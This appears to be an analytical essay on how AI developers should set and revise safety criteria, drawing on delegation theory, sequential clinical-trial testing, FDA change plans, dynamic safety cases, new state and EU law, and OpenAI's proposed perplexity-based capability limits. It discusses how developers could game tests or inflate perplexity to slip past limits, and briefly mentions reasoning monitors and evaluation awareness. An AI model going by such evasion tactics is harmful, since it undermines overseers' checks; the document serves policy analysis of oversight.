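An AI company could face the same problem. Suppose preparing safeguards while a model is in training causes a loss of 2 in some unit, releasing the model without them causes a loss of 6, including all harm to outsiders, and delaying a finished model to build them causes a loss of 10. If the model is ready and the safeguards aren't, releasing it causes the smaller loss. Product teams who expect managers to release it can work on new features instead of safeguards, and the total loss is 6. If managers had committed in advance to delaying, the teams would have prepared the safeguards and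 the loss would have been 2. The managers are unbiased and know the size of every loss, yet they are better off without discretion.

The illustration treats s as a fact that people discover, but a developer's earlier work partly determines how strict the standard needs to be. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon study agents whose effort affects the situation they later judge, and find that a minimum can be the best rule in that case too.

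Kydland and Prescott's rules can respond to new information by specifying different actions for different circumstances, as an if-then commitment does. They prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. They want to limit policymakers' discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

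### When being too lax is worse than being too strict

Squared distance penalizes a standard that is too lax no more than one that is too strict by the same amount. This is a poor model when laxity could lead to catastrophe. If being too lax is k times as bad, the fourth step of the derivation gives a rate of m² − kb², and the best minimum rises to b√k.

With k = 9 and a bias of b = 0.2, the best minimum is 0.6, with a loss of 0.17. The best fixed rule is 0.75, with a loss of 0.19, while full discretion has a loss of 0.36. At this bias, discretion did better than the fixed rule only when the two kinds of error were equally bad. The fixed rule is now better once b exceeds 0.14, half the earlier threshold. The possibility of catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for committing early as well as for being strict. It doesn't justify setting the minimum as high as possible, because withholding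 a safe and useful system is still a loss.

### Pressure that grows with the danger

The example also assumes the bias stays the same however dangerous the system is. In practice it may grow with the danger, because the strictest safeguards tend to be the most burdensome. Karnofsky, for instance, felt pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments mainly over the highest thresholds.

Suppose the decision-maker always sets the standard at 70% of the right level. The average loss under full discretion is then 0.030, and no single minimum reduces it. A modest minimum changes the decision only when the right level is low, and in those cases the decision-maker was already nearly right. A higher minimum is too strict for many safe systems.

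A capability threshold solves much of this problem. If a test can show whether s is above 0.5, the rule can require a level of at least 0.75 when it is and leave the decision-maker free otherwise. This cuts the average loss by more than half, to 0.014. A threshold also helps when the bias is constant. With b = 0.2, requiring a level of at least 0.2 when s is below the threshold and at least 0.7 when it is above reduces the loss from 0.029 to 0.019.

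Both results depend on a test that the decision-maker can't manipulate. Otherwise the pressure that distorted its choice of safeguards will distort the test result instead.

### A stricter version of the wrong test

On a single scale, a higher level always means more protection. But in the hacking example, tightening the pass mark from 10% of tasks solved to 5% may do nothing about a model that is dangerous because it coaches novices. The minimum, the fixed rule and discretion over the pass mark would then all leave the same risk in place, and the figures in the table would not apply to it.

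A strict minimum could make things worse by drawing effort away from other protections, as Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did. Letting the developer raise the pass mark would help little, because the developer needs to be able to replace the test. A rule that permits only stricter choices can't settle whether a replacement is acceptable, because a new test isn't simply stricter or looser than the old one.

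### A biased author

We have assumed so far that the rule's author wants exactly the right level of strictness. But a company that writes its own policy may want a less strict rule than the public should want, even before it faces the full pressure of a launch.

If the rule's author prefers a level that is too low by a, the author's best minimum is b − 2a instead of b. With b = 0.4 and a = 0.1, the author sets the minimum at 0.2, and the average loss rises from 0.075 to 0.088, still well below the 0.160 under discretion. But if the author is as biased as the later decision-maker, the minimum is so low that it never constrains anyone. Writing a rule early therefore helps only to the extent that its author is less biased than the person who later applies it.

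An overcautious author causes a different problem. A regulator's minimum improves on full discretion only if the regulator's excess caution is less than half the company's bias. With b = 0.2, a regulator that wants the standard to be 0.1 stricter than it should be will set a minimum of 0.4, which does no better than full discretion. This is a reason to look for independent authors, but not to assume that the strictest available author is the best one.

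### Rivals that gain from restraint

When a minimum holds one developer back, some of its customers may move to a less careful competitor. Suppose this adds 0.01 to the overall loss for every 0.1 by which the minimum raises a developer's standard above the level it prefers. The best minimum then falls by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.1 when b is 0.2. If the extra loss is four times as large, no minimum is worth having.

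A minimum that applied to every developer would remove this extra loss, and the best level would return to 0.2. A developer's restraint might instead persuade others to follow, and then its best minimum would be higher than b. If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would exploit a pause, a developer acting alone should commit to less than a law should require of everyone, even if the developer and lawmakers have the same information about the danger.

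### A company that can rewrite its own minimum

The derivation assumes that the decision-maker obeys the minimum. In Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 paper, the principal can break a promise, and keeps it only while the immediate gain from breaking it is no greater than the later loss from being trusted less. They have in mind an owner tempted to overrule employees, but the same condition applies to a company tempted to drop its own safety rule.

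If the company can rewrite the minimum without penalty, the result is the same as full discretion. Suppose instead that breaking the rule is as bad for the company as accepting a level that is b away from the one it prefers. It will then keep the minimum when s is above b and break it when s is below b, which halves the minimum's benefit over discretion. With b = 0.4, the average loss rises from 0.075 to 0.117, so the company would have done better under an enforceable fixed rule.

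When the company breaks the minimum, s is below b, so the minimum is stricter than it should be. The company can truthfully say so, and an outsider who checks will agree. But the company then chooses s − b, which is too lax. A sound argument for relaxing a rule therefore doesn't by itself justify the level the company wants instead. Kydland and Prescott's suggestion of a delay before new rules take effect would help here, because the company couldn't apply the weaker standard to a model it was already waiting to release.

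## How can criteria be revised without being bent to fit the results?

Medical researchers and device makers also need to react to new results and often have a financial interest in how they react, so they use more detailed methods than a simple delay. They set the rules for revision in advance, including how often they may look at the results and which changes they may make without asking anyone.

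### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers running a clinical trial usually want to check the results before it ends, since they should stop giving patients a placebo if the drug clearly works. By convention, they call a result significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated that if researchers apply this standard at five equally spaced checks and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. With ten checks, it reaches about 19%.

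If each look used new patients, the chance of at least one false positive in five looks would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real chance is lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results are correlated. The correlation between an earlier look i and a later look j is √(i/j), which is 0.45 for the first and fifth looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. Researchers know these correlations before the trial begins, so they can calculate stricter significance levels that bring the total chance of a false positive back to 5%.

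Many sets of levels would do this. Pocock (1977) used the same level at every look. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) required very strong evidence at early looks and relaxed the level towards the end.

| Look | Usual level | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total chance of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

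Pocock's levels make it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the last look. If the last look gives a result that chance would produce 3% of the time, the trial succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's levels but fails under Pocock's. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers using Pocock's levels must also plan for about 21% more patients than in a trial with a single look, compared with about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's. Either choice is legitimate if researchers make it beforehand, but if they wait until the last look to choose, the total chance of a false positive exceeds 5% again.

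Lan and DeMets (1983) showed that researchers don't have to fix the number of looks. They can decide in advance how much of the 5% to use up by each stage of the trial, then calculate the significance level for each look when it happens. If the latest results seem promising, they still can't add a look for that reason.

An AI developer has a similar problem if it retests a model that has failed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by mistake, and the developer may try up to five times with new tasks and release the model at the first pass. If the results are independent, the chance of a wrong release is 23%. The developer could bring it back to 5% by making the test strict enough that the chance is about 1% per attempt. Statisticians can calculate the levels for a trial because they know how results vary when a drug does nothing. But nobody knows how often a dangerous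 model would pass a given test, so a developer can fix the number of retries in advance and make each one stricter, but it can't calculate how much stricter.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Makers of medical software often want to retrain it on new data after it goes on sale. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the maker can make the planned changes without another submission.

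In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker to include three things in a plan: a description of each intended change, a protocol for making and testing the changes, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, both individually and together. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance a new version must reach, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.

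For example, suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner if the retrained version still catches at least 90% of strokes in a test set that the developers never use for training. If the retrained version catches only 87%, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't lower the figure to 85% on its own, because a change to the plan generally needs the FDA's approval. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as selling the software to diagnose strokes without a doctor, generally needs approval too.

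Congress also anticipated that many small changes might add up. Makers of lower-risk devices usually have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that existing product has been changed under one of these plans, they must use the version the FDA originally cleared as the comparison. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last updated one. A frontier AI developer has no such fixed baseline if it argues only that its new model adds little risk beyond that of existing models.

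These plans are a good precedent for changing a product under fixed criteria, but a weaker one for changing the criteria themselves. The stroke software can change considerably while the 90% requirement stays the same. AI developers often need to revise the requirement or the test itself, and in that case the FDA requires the maker to come back and ask. This works because there is an agency to ask, and it can keep the device off the market.

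### Connecting a safety case to live measurements

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose a way to notice when a safety case needs revision, using two techniques from work on self-driving vehicles. First, developers write the safety argument in a form that software can check against the current state of the AI system. Second, they attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and the claim is in doubt if the limit is passed.

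In the hacking example, the developer claims that its tests bring out the model's full ability. The indicator for this claim could be the gap between the official score and the best score anyone has achieved with newer tools, with a limit of five percentage points. For the claim that the model doesn't help novices, the indicator could be the number of confirmed attacks in which a novice used the model. When an indicator passes its limit, the software finds every claim that depends on the one it tracks. Staff then investigate, and revise the argument, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. The update is only partly automatic, because people still have to decide whether the revised argument is good enough.

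Indicators also have the repeated-looks problem, since each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the developer expects an average of one confirmed novice attack a month and sets an alarm to go off at four. If the true rate hasn't changed and attacks occur independently, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any month and 20% over a year. With ten such indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 90%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, so the developer should set the limits for all its indicators together. It should also decide in advance who may close an alert, since OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue.

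Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, a general outline that doesn't describe a real model. No developer appears to have published a dynamic safety case for a frontier model in use. The nearest thing is OpenAI's plan to stop training when a measurement such as evaluation awareness crosses a blocking threshold. An indicator that counts attacks can't protect anyone from the first one, so, as Cârlan and colleagues stress, the first version of the argument has to be right where the possible harm is severe.

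### Four rules for honest revision

Adapting these methods to an AI developer's own criteria gives four rules:

- The developer may tighten a criterion at any time, but may loosen one only after outside review.
- It publishes its reasons for every change and keeps the old versions public.
- It scores the next model under both the old and the new criteria.
- Every test and threshold has an expiry date.

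Criteria should be harder to loosen than to tighten if, as in the model of delegation, a minimum helps because the decision-maker tends to want too little safety. But this rule can make criteria too strict. Suppose that evidence shows ten times over several years that a criterion is wrong by one step, with an even chance each time that it is too lax or too strict. If the developer always tightens when it should, but reviewers approve only half of the justified requests to loosen, the criterion will end up, on average, 2.5 steps too strict. Reviewers who reject every request will make this worse, so reviewers should have a deadline and give reasons for a refusal.

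A developer can also hide a weakened criterion among improvements. It might drop a threshold that its next model is about to cross and add a stricter one that no model will approach for years. The new policy could look tougher overall while letting the developer release its next model sooner. To prevent this, reviewers have to judge each change separately. Anthropic's February 2026 policy would have needed this kind of review because it removed the commitment to pause while adding risk reports and a public roadmap. The additions may have been valuable, but they were not a reason to approve the removal.

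A capable writer can find a respectable reason for almost any change to the criteria, so keeping the old versions public is more useful than publishing reasons. Readers can then look for changes that the developer didn't mention. Claesen and colleagues compared psychology papers with their preregistered plans and found undisclosed departures. But publication only informs people, so it stops a bad revision only if a customer, a government or the company's own staff are willing to object.

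Scoring the next model under both the old and new criteria separates a change in the model from a change in the measurement. If a new model scores 5% where the last one scored 15%, and the developer replaced the test in between, nobody can tell from those numbers whether the new model is weaker. The extra test takes time and money, though usually much less than training the model. The developer must also decide beforehand which result counts if the two disagree, because otherwise it could pick the more convenient one. Requiring the model to pass both tests avoids this problem, but more models that are safe will fail.

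An expiry date forces a developer to reconsider a test even if nobody has reported a fault. If the requirement lapses when the test expires, a developer can escape it by doing nothing. If the developer instead has to treat its models as over the threshold until it has an approved replacement, it has a good reason to start writing one early. For example, if a new test takes four months to write and review, and unnecessary safeguards reduce revenue by $3 million a month, a developer that starts work on the day the old test expires will lose $12 million that it could have kept by starting four months sooner.

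### When the hacking test proves too easy

Suppose the developer in the hacking example builds a new model that solves 64 of the 100 tasks. The pass mark is under 10%, so the developer must add filters and access limits before release. Its evaluators then point out that the practice networks are much easier to attack than real ones, because each has only one flaw and nobody is watching for intruders. The evaluators write 100 new tasks in which an attacker has to combine several flaws and avoid detection. The model solves 6 of them, so it now passes if the developer keeps the 10% mark.

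Making the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation harder loosens the standard, even though the evaluators can truthfully call it a harder test, because a developer passes when its model does badly. The developer can check whether a revision loosens or tightens the standard by running several older models on both versions. If their scores fall on the new version and the pass mark stays the same, the revision loosens the standard and needs outside review. During the review, the old test still applies to the model awaiting release.

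The reviewer first needs to find out why the developer set the mark at 10%. Suppose it was because people with just enough skill to carry out the main steps of a real attack solved 10% of the old tasks. The reviewer asks similar people to try the new tasks, and they solve 2%. The equivalent pass mark is therefore 2%, and the model fails the new test as well. Exam boards use a similar method, called equating, when they replace one version of an exam with another.

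When the mark is 2% on 100 tasks, chance can easily change the result. A model with a true success rate of 1% would solve two or more tasks, and so fail, about 26% of the time. A model with a true rate of 4% would pass about 9% of the time. With 500 tasks, these error rates fall to about 3% and under 1%. The reviewer might approve the new test on condition that the developer writes 400 more tasks.

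The developer later builds a smaller model and scores it on both versions of the test. The model solves 14% of the old tasks and 1% of the new ones, so it fails the old test and passes the new one. This disagreement exposes a fault in the revision, which made the test a better measure of skilled hacking but less relevant to the original claim. That claim was that the model doesn't help novices exploit known flaws, and novices are likely to attack the most poorly defended companies, whose networks resemble the old tasks.

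The reviewer could then keep the easy tasks for the claim about novices and use the hard ones for a separate claim about more skilled attackers. If the old test was set to expire after 12 months or when a model solved 80% of its tasks, the developer would still have to refresh it, perhaps with new tasks of the same difficulty.

Here, the four rules kept the developer from releasing the first model on the basis of the new tasks, and they produced a comparison that revealed the mistake. But they did not guarantee a good test, because they depended on a reviewer who asked what the pass mark meant. A reviewer who checked only that the new tasks worked properly would have approved the change, much as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it.

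### What the law requires

California and New York now have laws on how developers write and change their safety frameworks. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and its main duties are already in effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

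The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer states beforehand | How it sets and assesses thresholds, applies safeguards, and decides when to update the framework | Measurable risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable |
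| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework is inadequate |
| After a change | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Record what changed and why, with a date and version number, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |

The New York State Senate text (2026) requires a developer to describe "any criteria that trigger updates" to its framework, so the developer has to write down part of its revision procedure in advance. But the developer chooses those criteria, just as it chooses its thresholds. It could comply by stating that it updates the framework whenever its managers see fit.

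Neither state requires a developer to get outside approval before loosening its framework. A developer breaks the law if it ignores a threshold in its framework, but it can avoid this by removing the threshold first, though it must then publish a justification. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

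The 30-day period also allows a developer to apply a weaker rule before the public learns about it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard. If California's rule had been in force and the change had counted as material, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after the announcement to publish the new version and its reasons. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* would be stronger if it required developers to publish a loosened criterion 30 days before using it, while still letting them tighten one immediately.

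By the time they deploy a new frontier model, large developers in New York must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published one if a dispute arises.

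The financial penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90% before the law took effect, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The duty to publish may influence companies more than the fine, because customers, investors and staff can also react to a poor justification.

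Before a signatory to the EU code puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If it later has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined, for instance because better tools have made the model more capable, it must update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

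None of the three systems requires a developer to score its next model under both old and new criteria. Old thresholds don't expire automatically either, since a developer can keep them after the annual review. From January 2028, the New York state office that carries out the Act must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

### OpenAI's adjustable limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, may become relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even an AI that shares human aims perfectly might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each limit. The limits could rise as confidence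 in methods for safety, security and alignment increases, and as human capabilities grow.

They want the same limits for every developer because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. OpenAI had paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. This problem led Anthropic to withdraw its own commitment to pause, and a shared limit would address it if the other companies agreed to the limit and followed it.

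The weak point is the condition for raising a limit. Confidence in safety methods can grow because someone has tested them, or because nothing has gone wrong for a while, which is how the Nimrod's engineers became confident. Human capabilities are also hard to define. If people working with AI tools count as more capable, every new model could help justify a higher limit for the next.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested something firmer eight days earlier. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks for an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This would tie loosening the limit to a technical result that others could examine. But he named no first limit, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief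 Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he didn't specify how to measure the achievement or who would verify it.

Altman and Brockman didn't settle these questions either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called their proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". Amodei's proposals of the same day are more specific about enforcement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to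 block their training or release.

### Is perplexity a good measure?

OpenAI's preferred measure for these limits is perplexity, which is based on how well a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. Researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln p over the whole text to get the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower values mean better predictions.

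Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the correct tokens rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that mean would be about 50%, though he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

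The measure has an advantage over a set of tasks because a model won't get a perfect score and leave researchers with nothing to measure. Developers can also calculate it before the later stages of training, when they don't yet know what the model can do. But Pachocki acknowledges that the abilities at each level weren't predictable. A limit at 0.70 would therefore make developers stop and check at that level, but it wouldn't show that models become dangerous there.

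Log-perplexities are hard to compare across companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with the values of −ln p adding up to 200 for each. If one company's method splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who suggests dividing the total by the text's length in bytes, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which it could compare directly with OpenAI's figures because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same private test text. Companies without that permission can't make the comparison or check OpenAI's numbers.

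A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and had taught its models to reason step by step in between. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. He compared the perplexity of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the limit would have cut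 the rate of progress by about half. Ivanov says this figure may not hold for the leading companies, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into later training.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether OpenAI's use of code made recent models look better, since developers now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and other text, and found that the type of text made little difference to his result. This answers part of Ord's concern, though Ivanov tested different models from those on OpenAI's graph.

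Scores will also become harder to interpret as models approach the lowest possible value. Some text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.60, the 0.08 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about 21% of the avoidable error, while an improvement of 0.02, from 0.70 to 0.68, would remove 20%. The smaller step could then matter as much as the larger one, and evenly spaced limits would be too far apart near the floor.

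Pachocki also points out that perplexity has kept tracking general ability even though many research teams have worked hard for years to reduce it. But those teams wanted a low score, while a company under a limit would benefit from a high one. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this, but a company might find subtler ways to raise its model's perplexity.

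Altman and Brockman expect to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. But if models at the same perplexity gain several points of ability every year, as Ivanov estimates, an unchanged limit already allows more ability over time. Developers would have to tighten the limit each year to hold ability steady until monitoring improves.
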